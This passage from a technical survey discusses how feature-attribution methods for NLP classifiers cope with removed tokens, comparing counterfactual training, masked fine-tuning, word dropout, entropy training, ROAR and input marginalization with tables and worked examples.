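Comparing probabilities is better than comparing predicted classes. If a review has lost every word that expresses an opinion, a good classifier should give a probability close to 0.50. Two models trained with different seeds may give 0.49 and 0.51, so they predict different classes even though they behave almost identically. Probabilities of 0.05 and 0.95 on the same review would indicate a real problem.

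Agreement is harder to interpret because the models normally start from the same pretrained weights and learn from the same examples, so they can share a fault. If all of them are biased towards "negative" whenever a sentence lacks a verb, they will agree and still give misleading scores. Measuring missingness bias would detect a shared skew of this kind.

The check also requires the most computation. Fine-tuning RoBERTa-base once on SST-2 took Madsen and colleagues an hour and 19 minutes, so five seeds would take more than six and a half hours, compared with nine minutes for MaSF. The check is impossible if one can only query the model. Even when retraining is possible, the result describes the training procedure as a whole rather than the specific classifier in use.

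## Fine-tuning with random masking

If a classifier handles reduced inputs badly, one remedy is to include texts with missing tokens in its fine-tuning data. Such texts are then no longer out of distribution when an explanation method produces them. Several groups have proposed versions of this idea, which differ in how much text they remove and in what they train the model to predict from the rest.

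### Counterfactual training

Hase and colleagues call their version counterfactual training. It changes each batch of fine-tuning data as follows:

1. For each example, pick 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% at random as the share of tokens to keep.
2. Choose that share of the tokens at random and remove the rest with the chosen removal operator.
3. Add the reduced copy to the batch with the same label as the original, and train on both.

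Adding a reduced copy of each review turns a batch of 32 into a batch of 64. The reduced copy of a 20-token review has one, two, four or ten tokens left.

Explanation methods choose which tokens to remove rather than removing them at random, so ideally they would also produce the training copies. That would take too much compute, because a single explanation can take 1,000 runs of the model. The explanations would also keep changing as training changed the weights. Hase and colleagues tried using real explanations only in the last pass through the data. The resulting sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores were sometimes similar to those of ordinary models. They took this as a sign that training with real explanations had made the models less robust than training with random removal did.

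On complete texts, counterfactual training lowered BERT's accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six datasets. The largest loss was on Evidence Inference, a set of questions about clinical trials, where accuracy fell from 58.81% to 57.35%. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, accuracy rose from 89.66% to 89.72%. Each figure comes from the best of ten training runs and has a margin of error between 0.7 and 3.1 points, so the individual differences are not reliable, although accuracy fell on five of the six datasets.

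The gain on reduced inputs was much larger. On SNLI examples with random tokens missing, accuracy was up to 22.9 points higher than after ordinary fine-tuning. The method of removing tokens also mattered far less, although attention masking still beat the zero vector by 2.23 points with 80% of the tokens removed. For models trained this way, Hase and colleagues recommend attention masking, the mask token or deletion.

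They interpret the gain as evidence that the reduced inputs are now much closer to the model's training distribution. But because the copies keep their original labels, counterfactual training also teaches BERT to predict the label from any cue in the few remaining words. SNLI has many such cues, as hypothesis-only baselines show. Learning to use them would raise BERT's accuracy on fragments even if their form had never been a problem, so it may explain part of the gain.

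### Why explanation scores got worse

After counterfactual training, explanations generally scored worse on sufficiency and comprehensiveness. The table shows the results for random search, which tries up to 1,000 random sets of tokens at each size and keeps the one with the best score. Scores are in percentage points, and lower is better for sufficiency while higher is better for comprehensiveness.

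| Dataset | Sufficiency, ordinary | Sufficiency, counterfactual training | Comprehensiveness, ordinary | Comprehensiveness, counterfactual training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | −1.54 | 15.38 | 87.36 | 84.63 |
| BoolQ | −0.58 | −2.51 | 55.78 | 31.62 |
| Evidence Inference | −17.05 | −12.69 | 42.81 | 26.48 |
| FEVER | −1.51 | −1.24 | 32.47 | 18.84 |
| MultiRC | −7.42 | −5.97 | 35.29 | 22.19 |
| SST-2 | −0.91 | 2.70 | 56.11 | 48.98 |

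The SNLI results suggest that a model can get a worse sufficiency score because its confidence better matches the evidence. An SNLI example averages about 24 tokens, so keeping 5% leaves two, and a person could rarely tell from two tokens whether one sentence entails another. Yet averaged over the four sizes, the ordinary model was slightly more confident on the selected fragments than on the complete examples. After counterfactual training, its confidence was about 15 points lower on the fragments than on the complete text.

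A search keeps only the most favourable result, so erratic outputs can inflate its score. If one random selection in 200 pushed a model's confidence close to 1, a search of 1,000 independent selections would find at least one such selection 99% of the time. The tokens it found would look like an excellent explanation, although their high score came from chance. Hase and colleagues therefore argue against preferring ordinary models for being easier to explain.

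The results for integrated gradients fit this account. That method doesn't select tokens by comparing scores for different choices, so it is less likely to select tokens just because they produce strange outputs. After counterfactual training, its sufficiency improved on all five datasets for which Hase and colleagues report it, for example from 43.76 to 32.91 on SNLI.

The fall in comprehensiveness is harder to interpret. A model trained on fragments may have learned to use whatever evidence is left, so that removing the most important words really does lower its confidence less. The lower score would then describe the new model accurately without showing that the old score was wrong. Sufficiency scores are still negative on four datasets, so even after counterfactual training, a search can find fragments on which the model is more confident than on the full text. Some of these scores may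 be due to long passages with distracting sentences, and others to selecting the best of 1,000 attempts.

### Masked fine-tuning

When counterfactual training removes tokens, it removes at least half of the text, apart from rounding. Leave-one-out removes only one token, and most of the inputs for comprehensiveness keep at least 80% of the text. These inputs are between the fragments and the complete texts in the training data in length. The model will probably handle them better than it did before fine-tuning, but strictly speaking it has not trained on them.

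Madsen and colleagues cover the whole range with masked fine-tuning. Their procedure for each batch is:

1. Leave every second example intact.
2. For each of the others, draw a masking rate between 0 and 100%, with every value equally likely.
3. Replace each token with the mask token with that probability, independently of the other tokens.
4. Train on the whole batch with the original labels.

The batch stays the same size, so half the examples in each pass appear only in masked form, with new masks every pass. The validation data, used to choose which pass's model to keep, consist of one intact copy and one masked copy. Without the masked copy, the procedure could select a model that works well on complete texts but has not yet learned to handle masks.

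### Word dropout for models that predict the next word

*Rationales for Sequential Predictions* (Vafa, Blei and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar method for models that generate text. The goal is to find the smallest set of earlier words from which a model would still predict the same next word. In a sentence about the Supreme Court rejecting a challenge to the death penalty, GPT-2 needed only "Supreme", "Court", "challenge" and "the" to predict "constitutionality".

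The search starts with no words and repeatedly adds the one that most increases the probability of the target. Input reduction removes words, so it reaches very short inputs last, whereas this search depends on them from its first step. It therefore needs a model that makes sensible predictions from one or two words.

There is an exact definition of a sensible prediction here. Suppose that a model knows the first word of a text but not the second. Its probability for the third word should be an average over everything the second word might have been:

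p(third | first) = Σ f(third | first, k) · f(k | first), summed over every word k in the vocabulary

Computing this average directly is impractical when many words are missing, so Vafa and colleagues train the network to produce it in a single run. They hide random words and maximise the log-probability of each next word given the visible words before it. In theory, a model that does this perfectly gives the correct probability for every set of visible words. They also train the model on complete text so that it keeps its normal performance.

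They demonstrate the effect on an artificial language. Each string has 17 random binary digits, an equals sign, and a final digit that shows whether zeros or ones were in the majority. The correct probability that ones are in the majority is 0.60 if the only visible digit is a 1, and 0.93 if the only visible digits are five 1s. The predictions of a model with ordinary training did not reflect this uncertainty, while those of a model trained with word dropout came close to the correct probabilities. The two models predicted equally well from complete strings.

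When the only word visible to GPT-2 was "the", in any position other than the first, its top prediction for the next word was also "the". Fine-tuning with word dropout largely removed this fault without making GPT-2 worse at predicting complete text.

If every set of visible tokens is equally likely, most training inputs have about half their tokens missing. Vafa and colleagues changed the sampling to get a wider spread of lengths. The next table gives the percentage of reduced training inputs with each number of tokens missing, for a text of 20 tokens.

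| Tokens missing | Counterfactual training | Masked fine-tuning | Every set equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4.8 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 25 | 4.8 | 17.6 |
| 16 | 25 | 4.8 | 0.5 |
| 19 | 25 | 4.8 | 0.002 |
| 20 | 0 | 4.8 | 0.0001 |

Masked fine-tuning chooses the masking rate at random, so a 20-token input is equally likely to be missing any number of tokens from 0 to 20. This makes it the best fit for using both leave-one-out and sufficiency on the same model.

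### Results on intact and masked text

Madsen and colleagues tested masked fine-tuning with the base and large versions of RoBERTa on 16 classification datasets, using five seeds for each. On intact text, the models performed as well as they did after ordinary fine-tuning, and slightly better on some tasks. Masking every training example instead of half of them lowered performance on intact text and often prevented training from converging.

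When every token was masked, models fine-tuned with random masking matched the baseline of always guessing the most common class, while ordinary models on average did not. Inputs masked according to each attribution method consistently passed MaSF, the statistical test on every layer, only when the model had been fine-tuned with masking. The difference was smaller on BoolQ, where the ordinary model still seemed able to process masks to some extent. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning on only 7,542 examples did not completely erase what the model had learned about the mask token in pretraining.

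Another of their results suggests that ordinary fine-tuning erases this knowledge gradually. Training only on intact texts often worked too, as long as the model was taken from the pass that did best on masked validation data. Comparing saved models on masked text may therefore be a quick first step for a team that has kept one from each pass. Madsen and colleagues still recommend masking in training because it worked in all cases.

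On the artificial datasets bAbI-2 and bAbI-3, as many as three of the five training runs with the large RoBERTa model failed to converge. The averages over all datasets exclude failed runs, so the finding of no loss applies only to runs that converged. The researchers used standard settings designed for other tasks and think tuning them would probably help. Masked fine-tuning also needs more passes through the data, sometimes about twice as many.

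### Training for uncertainty instead

Before either of these methods, Feng and colleagues had proposed nearly the opposite. They considered their models' confidence on one or two leftover words unjustified, so they trained the models to be unsure about such remnants. Their objective, which training maximises, is

Σ log f(y | x) + λ · Σ H(f(· | x̃))

The first sum runs over ordinary examples x with their labels y and rewards correct predictions. The second runs over remnants x̃ that input reduction produced from the training data. H is the entropy of the model's predicted probabilities, which is highest when all classes are equally likely. With two classes, it is 0.69 at probabilities of 0.50 and 0.50, and 0.20 at 0.95 and 0.05. The constant λ sets the weight given to uncertainty on remnants, and was 0.001 for SQuAD and SNLI.

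Fine-tuning started from a trained model and alternated between two batches of ordinary examples and two batches of remnants, the text left after deleting tokens. Input reduction was then run again on the fine-tuned model.

| Task | Remnant length before | Remnant length after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 2.27 | 4.97 | 77.41 | 78.03 |
| SNLI | 1.50 | 2.20 | 85.71 | 85.72 |
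| VQA | 2.30 | 2.87 | 61.61 | 61.54 |

Input reduction had cut the question about Tesla and Astor's money to "did". It now stopped at "spend Astor money on ?", with a confidence of 0.52 instead of 0.91. People also scored higher with the new reduced inputs, improving from 31.72 to 51.61 on SQuAD and from 40.60 to 51.85 on VQA. On SNLI, their score rose by a few points for entailment and contradiction but fell slightly for neutral examples.

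Longer remnants are easier to understand because they contain more words, which explains part of the improvement in people's scores. Comparing each remnant with the same number of random words controls for this. The share of workers who preferred the remnant rose from 53.70% to 62.75% on SQuAD but hardly changed on VQA, going from 61.60% to 61.88%.

Feng and colleagues also trained models to be uncertain about texts cut to the same lengths by removing random words. This did not make the remnants left by the search longer, so training on random fragments may not correct a model's behaviour on the fragments that a search picks out. That is a reason for caution about counterfactual training and masked fine-tuning too. However, the experiment used a different objective and older recurrent models, and masked fine-tuning passed the MaSF test on inputs masked by importance.

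### What label should a remnant have?

Keeping the label "positive" on a review that has lost all its positive words looks like a mistake. Hase and colleagues reply that the model also receives evidence that words are missing, such as the masks, and that the best prediction under those conditions is a calibrated one. Their argument follows from the usual training loss. Suppose that a particular remnant comes from a positive review in a share q of cases, and the model gives it a probability p of being positive. The average loss is

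−q · ln p − (1 − q) · ln(1 − p)

which is lowest when p = q. If 95% of the reviews that leave the remnant "superb" are positive, training pulls the model towards 0.95. If half of those that leave "is the" are positive, it pulls the model towards 0.50. The original labels thus teach the model how strong the remaining evidence is, even though each individual label may look unreasonable.

Entropy training pulls the model's prediction towards 0.50 for both remnants. This is right for "is the" but discards the evidence in "superb". The human scores on shortened contradictions suggest that real remnants can contain such evidence, as does a similar experiment by Longpre and colleagues.

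Training with the original labels also has a drawback, because it rewards the use of cues that people would call spurious. If most questions about a passage have the same answer, a model trained this way should give that answer confidently when the question is just "did". Its confidence would be calibrated, but it would still be ignoring the question, which Feng and colleagues consider a fault.

A separate label such as "not enough evidence" would teach the model to recognise damaged text. That may be useful in a product that receives incomplete queries, but it could harm attribution, because every word would look important if the model chose this label whenever a word was missing. Entropy training carries a milder form of the same risk if the model learns to be unsure about all incomplete text, even sentences missing only an article.

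The original label seems the better training target for leave-one-out and similar scores, because such scores then compare the evidence in the full text with the evidence left after deletion. Entropy training is better suited to a model that should give low-confidence predictions when a user's question is unintelligible.

The calibration argument applies to a model with enough data to learn these frequencies. Long remnants may be unique to one training example, so a large network could memorise their labels instead of learning how strong the evidence is. Drawing new masks in every pass makes memorisation harder but doesn't rule it out.

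### Measuring faithfulness on the masked model

Once a model can process masked text, researchers can test an explanation by masking the tokens ranked most important and checking whether performance falls faster than with random masking. Madsen and colleagues mask the text in the same 10% steps as for MaSF. Recomputing the importance scores after each step accounts for redundant words, which may become important only after others are masked.

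The metric is the area between the performance curve for random masking and the curve for the explanation. A positive area means the explanation is better than chance. Dividing it by the area for an ideal explanation, which would reduce performance to the fully masked level at once, gives a relative score. For example, with only three masking levels, suppose accuracy at 0%, 50% and 100% masking is 0.95, 0.80 and 0.50 for random tokens and 0.95, 0.60 and 0.50 for an explanation. The area is 0.10, the ideal area is 0.26, and the relative score is 38%.

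The next table gives the areas for RoBERTa-base, multiplied by 100. Beam search looks for the masking order that lowers performance fastest, keeping the ten best partial orders at each step. The signed version of a method ranks tokens that support the prediction above those that oppose it, while the absolute version ranks tokens by the size of their effect, regardless of direction.

| Attribution method | SST-2 | BoolQ | bAbI-2 |
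|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search, signed | 56.4 | 21.2 | 41.1 |
| Leave-one-out, signed | 51.6 | 26.3 | 40.2 |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 31.8 | 9.6 | 40.3 |
| Leave-one-out, absolute | 16.6 | 5.3 | 28.5 |
| Integrated gradients, absolute | 13.7 | 3.0 | 29.1 |
| Gradient size | 12.2 | 4.1 | 28.5 |
| Input times gradient, signed | −3.7 | −1.3 | 19.7 |

Leave-one-out and beam search did best overall, as Madsen and colleagues expected. Much of their lead comes from keeping the sign of each token's importance score. On SST-2, signed leave-one-out scores three times as high as the absolute version, which is only slightly ahead of the gradient methods. Signed methods can leave in the tokens that favor another class, which leads the model to wrong answers. Performance then falls below the fully masked level, and the relative score can exceed 100%, as it did for signed leave-one-out on SST-2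 (171%).

The test also favours methods that use masks. Beam search optimises the quantity the test measures, and leave-one-out masks one token at a time. Integrated gradients, by contrast, used a baseline of zero vectors, which masked fine-tuning does not include. A baseline made from the mask token's embedding would make the comparison fairer.

Beam search is also slow, because the number of runs grows with the square of the text's length. On bAbI-2 it took almost 21 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 39 minutes for leave-one-out. The researchers could not use it on datasets with long texts. Leave-one-out is probably the more practical choice, and it sometimes scores higher, as on BoolQ.

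#### The missing comparison

Madsen and colleagues claim that masked fine-tuning makes attribution methods more faithful, but they acknowledge that they never measured faithfulness without it. They argue that the result would be invalid because the test requires masked inputs, which are out of distribution for an ordinary model. They therefore support the claim with the theoretical argument, the good results for attribution methods that use masks, and a comparison with an older test that involves retraining. The good results are weak support because the test also works by masking.

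A test that doesn't depend on masks could fill the gap. Madsen and colleagues describe earlier work that planted artificial cues in real datasets and checked whether attribution methods found them. One could train an ordinary classifier and one fine-tuned with random masking on the same data, confirm that both rely on the planted word, and compare how highly leave-one-out ranks it in each.

### Retraining for every test

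The older test, ROAR (remove and retrain), comes from Hooker and colleagues' work on images. It removes the tokens that an explanation identifies as important from the whole dataset, trains a new model on what is left, and measures its accuracy. It repeats this at several removal levels and compares the results with random removal. Recursive ROAR, from earlier work by Madsen and others, removes a further 10% of the tokens at each step and recomputes the explanations with the newly trained model. This deals with redundant words in the same way as the recomputation described above.

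Both versions of ROAR require many training runs. Comparing four attribution methods and a random baseline at ten removal levels with five seeds would take 250 runs, while masked fine-tuning takes five. Madsen and colleagues needed 79 minutes to fine-tune RoBERTa-base on SST-2, and at that rate 250 runs would take about two weeks on one graphics processor. ROAR also needs explanations for the training data. In Madsen and colleagues' split of SST-2, the training set has 53,879 examples and the test set has 872.

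Retraining can also leak the correct label. This can happen when the explanations rank tokens by their support for the correct label and ROAR deletes the top ones. For example, "The acting is superb but the plot is dull" loses "superb" if its label is positive and "dull" if its label is negative. The retrained model can learn that a review with only its negative words left is probably positive. Its accuracy then stays high, so the explanation looks unfaithful even though it identified the important words. Madsen and colleagues think this leakage makes the performance curves in recursive ROAR oscillate.

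Explanations usually received higher relative scores with masked fine-tuning than with recursive ROAR. Gradient size scored 40.4% with masked fine-tuning and 26.1% with recursive ROAR on SST-2, and 96.3% and 57.8% on bAbI-2. For absolute integrated gradients on IMDB, the scores were almost the same, at 35.4% and 35.1%. Both the test and the model were different, so the higher scores don't show that the explanations improved.

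Even without leakage, ROAR measures models that nobody intends to use. Each new model can learn to use other evidence in the remaining text, so its accuracy reflects the dataset more than the deployed classifier. Hase and colleagues make a similar criticism of EVAL-X, which trains one additional model on reduced inputs and uses it only to evaluate explanations. EVAL-X requires much less computation than ROAR, but the additional model may rely on different words from the deployed classifier.

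### The objection that masked fine-tuning changes the model

The same objection applies to masked fine-tuning and counterfactual training, since they also produce a different model from ordinary fine-tuning. The usual reply is to deploy the new model, so that the explanations describe the system that makes the decisions. This is impossible with ROAR, which trains many temporary models. Performance on intact text either doesn't measurably drop or drops by an average of 0.7 points, so deploying the new model may be an easy choice for a team that is still building its classifier.

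Fine-tuning with random masking doesn't help anyone who has to explain decisions an existing classifier has already made. Madsen and colleagues list this as a significant limitation and say that developers need to consider faithfulness before deployment. An outside auditor usually can't retrain the model either. Explaining a replica fine-tuned with masking would bring back the problem with ROAR. The remaining options are to choose better substitutes for the missing words or to correct the outputs of the frozen model.

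The new model may also behave differently in ways its accuracy doesn't reflect. Masked fine-tuning on SNLI hides part or all of the premise in half of the training examples but leaves the hypothesis complete. When the whole premise is missing, the model is effectively training as a hypothesis-only baseline. It may therefore learn to rely more on cues in the hypothesis, even when the premise is available. On other tasks, training with missing words could make the model rely on more of the text, which might be an improvement.

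A team replacing an ordinary classifier with one fine-tuned with random masking can compare the two on complete texts, without deleting any tokens. Testing both on new examples where a suspected cue no longer predicts the label would show whether the masked model depends on that cue more. Comparing their individual predictions could reveal other differences.

A model's explanations may still depend on its random seed after counterfactual training. Hase and colleagues state that they cannot guarantee the training removes this influence. Training several masked models with different seeds and comparing their outputs on the same reduced inputs would show how much influence remains.

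### Decoder-only and diffusion models

Masked fine-tuning relies on what RoBERTa learned about the mask token in pretraining. A decoder-only model normally has no such token, and Madsen and colleagues expect adding support for masking to be more complex. They suggest replacing random input tokens with a new mask token while still training the model to predict the next token, either in fine-tuning or in an extra stage of pretraining. Another possibility is to convert the model into a masked language model, which they describe as fairly straightforward.

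They also suggest telling an instruction-tuned model in its prompt that some of the text is redacted. This requires no training, but the notice itself adds information. For example, a model might associate redactions with legal or classified documents and change its answer for that reason.

The experiments with GPT-2 show that word dropout can work on a small decoder-only model. Much larger models might need more than brief fine-tuning, and their providers may not allow it. *Noiser* (2025) compares attribution methods on six decoder-only models, from Qwen2-0.5B to gemma-2-9B, without any training or fine-tuning. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh change the input instead of the weights, and recommend generated replacement text, especially for off-the-shelf models.

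Other developers build support for masking into the model from the start. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* criticises earlier definitions of faithfulness for not giving conditions that a training procedure could be designed to meet. Its own definition includes a condition on masked inputs, which developers can meet by training on those inputs directly or by adding a term to the training objective that controls the model's behaviour on them. A diffusion model such as Steerling-8B is trained directly on masked inputs during pretraining.

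Diffusion models can still need fine-tuning, as in experiments where Piskorz and colleagues added extra masks after the prompt. Training the instruction-tuned version of LLaDA to make consistent predictions made it less sensitive to the masks and to the position of the relevant information in the prompt, but performance fell slightly. The base version also became considerably more confident in its answers.

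Keeping the prediction the same was a sensible goal there because the extra masks did not remove anything from the prompt. It would be the wrong goal for erasure, because a model trained to give the same answer whether "superb" is masked or visible would make the word look unimportant, however much the answer depended on it.

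## Averaging over the words a language model would fill in

Unlike masked fine-tuning, which changes the classifier so that it can handle a gap in the text, input marginalization leaves the classifier unchanged and averages its predictions over many infills. Kim and colleagues proposed it in 2020 to address the OOD problem, and Harbecke and Alt published a closely related method earlier that year.

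Both papers build on Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko (2008), who explained a single prediction by comparing it with the prediction when one attribute is unknown. The two papers add a language model to supply replacements that fit the sentence.

### Scoring one token

To score the token at position i, Kim and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Replace the token with the mask token and run BERT on the sentence. BERT gives each token in its vocabulary a likelihood of appearing at that position.
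2. Put each likely infill into the position in turn, run the classifier, and record its probability for the class of interest.
3. Average these probabilities, weighting each by the likelihood of its infill.
4. Compare the average with the classifier's probability for the original sentence.

With w for an infill and y for the class, the average is

p(y | x without i) = Σ p(y | x with w at i) · p(w | x without i), summed over the infills w

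and the attribution is a difference in log-odds:

score of i = log₂ odds( p(y | x) ) − log₂ odds( p(y | x without i) ), where odds(p) = p / (1 − p)

Only BERT receives the mask token, so the classifier runs on complete sentences throughout.

In an invented example, a classifier gives the review "It was a real pleasure to watch" a 0.98 probability of being positive, and BERT generates three infills for "pleasure".

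| Infill | Likelihood | Confidence in "positive" | Likelihood × confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| pleasure (the original) | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.686 |
| treat | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.180 |
| chore | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.020 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.886 |

The odds are 0.98/0.02 = 49 for the original sentence and 0.886/0.114 = 7.8 for the average. The score is therefore 5.61 − 2.96, or about 2.7. A score of 1 means the original token doubles the odds, so "pleasure" multiplies them by a little over six.

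Most of this score comes from "chore", although BERT gives it a likelihood of only 0.10. Without "chore", the average would be 0.96 and the score 0.9. Converting each prediction to log-odds before averaging, rather than after, would give a score of 1.3 instead of 2.7.

Log-odds also magnify changes in probability near 0 or 1. The average here is 0.094 below the original confidence. The same fall from a confidence of 0.60 would score only 0.55, so a high score in one sentence and a low score in another may reflect the same change.

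### The cut-off and the cost

BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 tokens, and running the classifier on each one at every position would take far too long, so Kim and colleagues keep only the infills with a likelihood above 0.00001. They divide the weighted sum by the total likelihood of the infills they kept, so that the weights again add up to 1.

The next table shows how well the scores with each cut-off correlate with the scores from the whole vocabulary. The last column gives the number of classifier runs for a sentence of 20 tokens, compared with 20 runs for leave-one-out.

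| Cut-off | Average infills per position | Correlation with full average | Runs for 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30,522 | 1 | 610,440 |
| 0.000001 | 3,186 | 0.9999 | 63,720 |
| 0.00001 | 791 | 0.9999 | 15,820 |
| 0.0001 | 171 | 0.9988 | 3,420 |
| 0.001 | 33 | 0.9928 | 660 |

A cut-off of 0.001 takes about a twenty-fourth as much computation as the chosen cut-off and changes the scores very little. It also works better than always taking the 100 most likely infills, which gave a correlation of 0.9823. Some positions have only two or three plausible infills and others have hundreds, and a likelihood cut-off adjusts to this.

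Kim and colleagues' formula divides by the total likelihood, but their pseudocode leaves this step out, so it is worth checking that an implementation includes it. Suppose that the classifier's confidence is 0.98 for every infill, and that the infills above the cut-off have a total likelihood of 0.98. The token makes no difference to the prediction, so its score should be zero. Without the division, the average is 0.96 and the token scores 1.0.

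### Removing several tokens

The same approach works for two tokens in principle. BERT first proposes infills for one position while both are masked, and then proposes infills for the other with each of the first set in place:

p(w, v | rest) = p(v | rest) · p(w | rest, v)

With 791 infills at each position, scoring a single pair of positions would take about 626,000 classifier runs. Comprehensiveness and LIME often remove half the tokens at once, so they could sample only a small fraction of the possible combinations. In Hase and colleagues' comparison, infilling had poor accuracy when many tokens were removed.

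In *Using Interpretation Methods for Model Enhancement*, Chen, Jiang and Tu (2024) train classifiers to give higher scores to the words that matter according to human annotators or simple rules. To compute those scores, they replace all such words in a sentence at once. Multiplying the likelihoods of the infills, as Kim and colleagues do, then often lets a single completed sentence dominate the average. If one completion uses five infills with a likelihood of 0.5 each and another uses five at 0.1 each, the first gets 3,125 times the weight.

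Chen, Jiang and Tu average the likelihoods instead, which reduces the ratio to five. More completions then influence the score, but the weights no longer correspond to the sentences' probabilities. The result works as a training signal but does not estimate the average in Kim and colleagues' formula.

### Harbecke and Alt's version

Harbecke and Alt draw 100 infills at random from BERT's distribution for each word. Likely infills come up more often, so a plain average of the 100 predictions already has the right weighting. A 20-word sentence needs at most 2,000 classifier runs, and fewer if one reuses the results for repeated infills. Sampling adds some random variation. If the classifier's output is near 0 for half the infills and near 1 for the other half, the standard error of the average is about 0.05.

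Their score is the difference in probability rather than in log-odds. For "pleasure", it would be 0.98 − 0.886 = 0.094. This choice has two convenient properties. First, a word's scores for the different classes always add up to zero, so a word cannot count in favour of every class at once. Log-odds scores are guaranteed to add up to zero only when there are two classes. Second, if a system averages the probabilities of several classifiers, its scores are the averages of theirs.

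They also report the standard deviation of the predictions over the infills, which measures how much the classifier's output could change with a different word at that position. This standard deviation doesn't depend on the word that was actually there.

One of their examples is the negative review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending", which a RoBERTa classifier labels correctly. The table gives some of BERT's infills for "forced".

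| Infill for "forced" | Times drawn out of 100 | Confidence in "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| familiar | 9 | 1 |
| warm | 4 | 0.0007 |
| cold | 3 | 1 |
| ancient | 3 | 0.074 |
| bold | 2 | 0.63 |
| wonderful | 2 | 0.0003 |

Harbecke and Alt found that "forced" scored high when they replaced it with a language model's infills, but not when they deleted it or replaced it with the unknown token. These results are compatible. Without "forced", the review still contains "condescending", and the classifier still labels it negative. The infills "warm" and "wonderful" add praise that the original lacked, and the classifier then labels the review positive. The high score shows that another word in that position could have reversed the label, which doesn't mean the label depended on "forced".

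Across whole datasets, the infilling scores had an average correlation with deletion scores of 0.60 on MNLI, a task like SNLI with text from many genres, and 0.52 on SST-2. The correlation was only 0.25 on CoLA, where the classifier judges whether a sentence is grammatical. This is probably because deleting a word often makes a sentence ungrammatical, while an infill usually keeps it grammatical. For example, deleting "They" from "They can sing" leaves "can sing", while infilling might produce "We can sing", so "They" looks essential under deletion but irrelevant under infilling.

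Harbecke and Alt present these correlations as evidence that infills lead to different explanations. They don't claim the experiments show which explanations are more faithful, and they note that no general test of this exists. They also warn that a language model can produce words that are grammatical but make no sense for the task.

### The original evidence for input marginalization

Kim and colleagues explained the predictions of their three SST-2 classifiers and a recurrent network trained on SNLI. None of these models was especially accurate. Their BERT model reached 85.8% on SST-2, compared with 94.5% for Harbecke and Alt's RoBERTa. The SNLI model reached 63.1%.

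The numerical comparisons with other removal operators all use SST-2.

| Measure | Sentences | Input marginalization | Padding token | Unknown token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area under deletion curve (lower is better) | 700 | 0.4972 | 0.5284 | 0.5170 |
| Average score of neutral words (closer to zero is better) | 500 | 0.053 | 0.175 | |
| Share of sentiment words among the ten highest scores (higher is better) | 100 | 0.72 | 0.64 | |

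Input marginalization did best on every measure, but each measure has a weakness. For the deletion curve, Kim and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring tokens with BERT's proposals, which favours scores computed partly with BERT. Input marginalization's advantage over the unknown token is also small, at about 4%.

The figures for neutral words would be more informative next to the same averages for sentiment words. If the averages for sentiment words shrank in the same proportion, the method would separate the two groups no better than before.

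The overlap with sentiment words depends on sentence length, because every word of a sentence with ten or fewer tokens is among the ten highest-scoring. The overlap also compares the scores with people's opinion of each word, so an explanation of a classifier that relied on the wrong words would do badly even if it were perfectly faithful.

In two negative reviews, the word "bit" softened "disappointing". Only input marginalization gave "bit" a negative score, meaning that it counted against the negative classification. BERT can fill the same position with stronger words such as "very", and "bit" makes the review less negative than those words do. Replacing "bit" with a padding token doesn't compare it with other words.

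Over 500 explanations on SNLI, hypothesis tokens scored twice as high as premise tokens. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to focus on the hypothesis because the dataset repeats its premises. This fits the success of hypothesis-only baselines on SNLI. The difference may also be partly due to hypotheses tending to be shorter, so that each token has a larger share of the content.

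### What the token adds to its context

The score also depends on the language model. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned BERT's word prediction on SST-2 for two passes through the data and recomputed the scores for the same classifier. In their examples, the score of "film" fell from 0.256 to 0.007 and that of "movie" from 0.631 to 0.321.

A little algebra shows why. The original word is usually among the infills. With q for its likelihood, f for the classifier's confidence in the original sentence, and m for the average confidence over all the other infills, Harbecke and Alt's score is

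f − ( q·f + (1 − q)·m ) = (1 − q) · (f − m)

For "pleasure", m is 0.667 and the score is 0.30 × 0.313 = 0.094. The score is the product of f − m, the effect of having this word instead of another, and 1 − q, which measures how unexpected the word was. Log-odds scores don't factor this way, but a higher q also lowers them when f is greater than m.

After some training on film reviews, BERT presumably predicted "film" more often, so q rose and the score fell, while the classifier stayed the same. Kim and colleagues count this as an improvement, because "film" doesn't indicate whether a review is positive. But the score would also have fallen if the classifier had relied heavily on "film".

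Both methods therefore measure what a token adds beyond what its context implies, so a predictable word scores near zero even if the classifier uses it. The scores are useful for finding words that gave the classifier new information, but can be misleading about which words it uses.

Leaving the original word out of the average would remove the factor 1 − q. "Pleasure" would then score 0.313, or 4.6 in log-odds. LIME does something similar for tabular data, where it replaces a discrete value only with other values. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), which compares 26 explanation methods, argues that this doesn't fully remove the feature, because the set of replacements still depends on the original value.

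### Conditional and interventional removal

Researchers working with other kinds of data have long argued about whether replacements should fit their context. Conditional removal draws the replacement from the distribution of values that occur alongside the remaining features, while interventional removal draws it from a distribution that ignores them. In *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) class input marginalization as conditional, with BERT supplying the distribution. An interventional version might draw words by their frequency in a corpus, which could produce "It was a real of to watch".

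Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that only interventional removal is right. They reason that a model's inputs cause its output, however the corresponding things in the world are related. To measure the effect of one input, one should therefore set it independently of the others, as an experimenter would.

In their example, a function takes two inputs and returns the first. In the data, the two inputs are always equal, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The table shows the effects when both are 1.

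| Comparison | Conditional | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| Both inputs known, minus only the second known | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Both inputs known, minus only the first known | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Only the second known, minus neither known | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 |

Janzing and colleagues object to the last row, where conditional removal gives credit to an input that the function ignores. They discuss Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over every possible set of other features. Conditional removal gives the unused input a Shapley value of 0.25.

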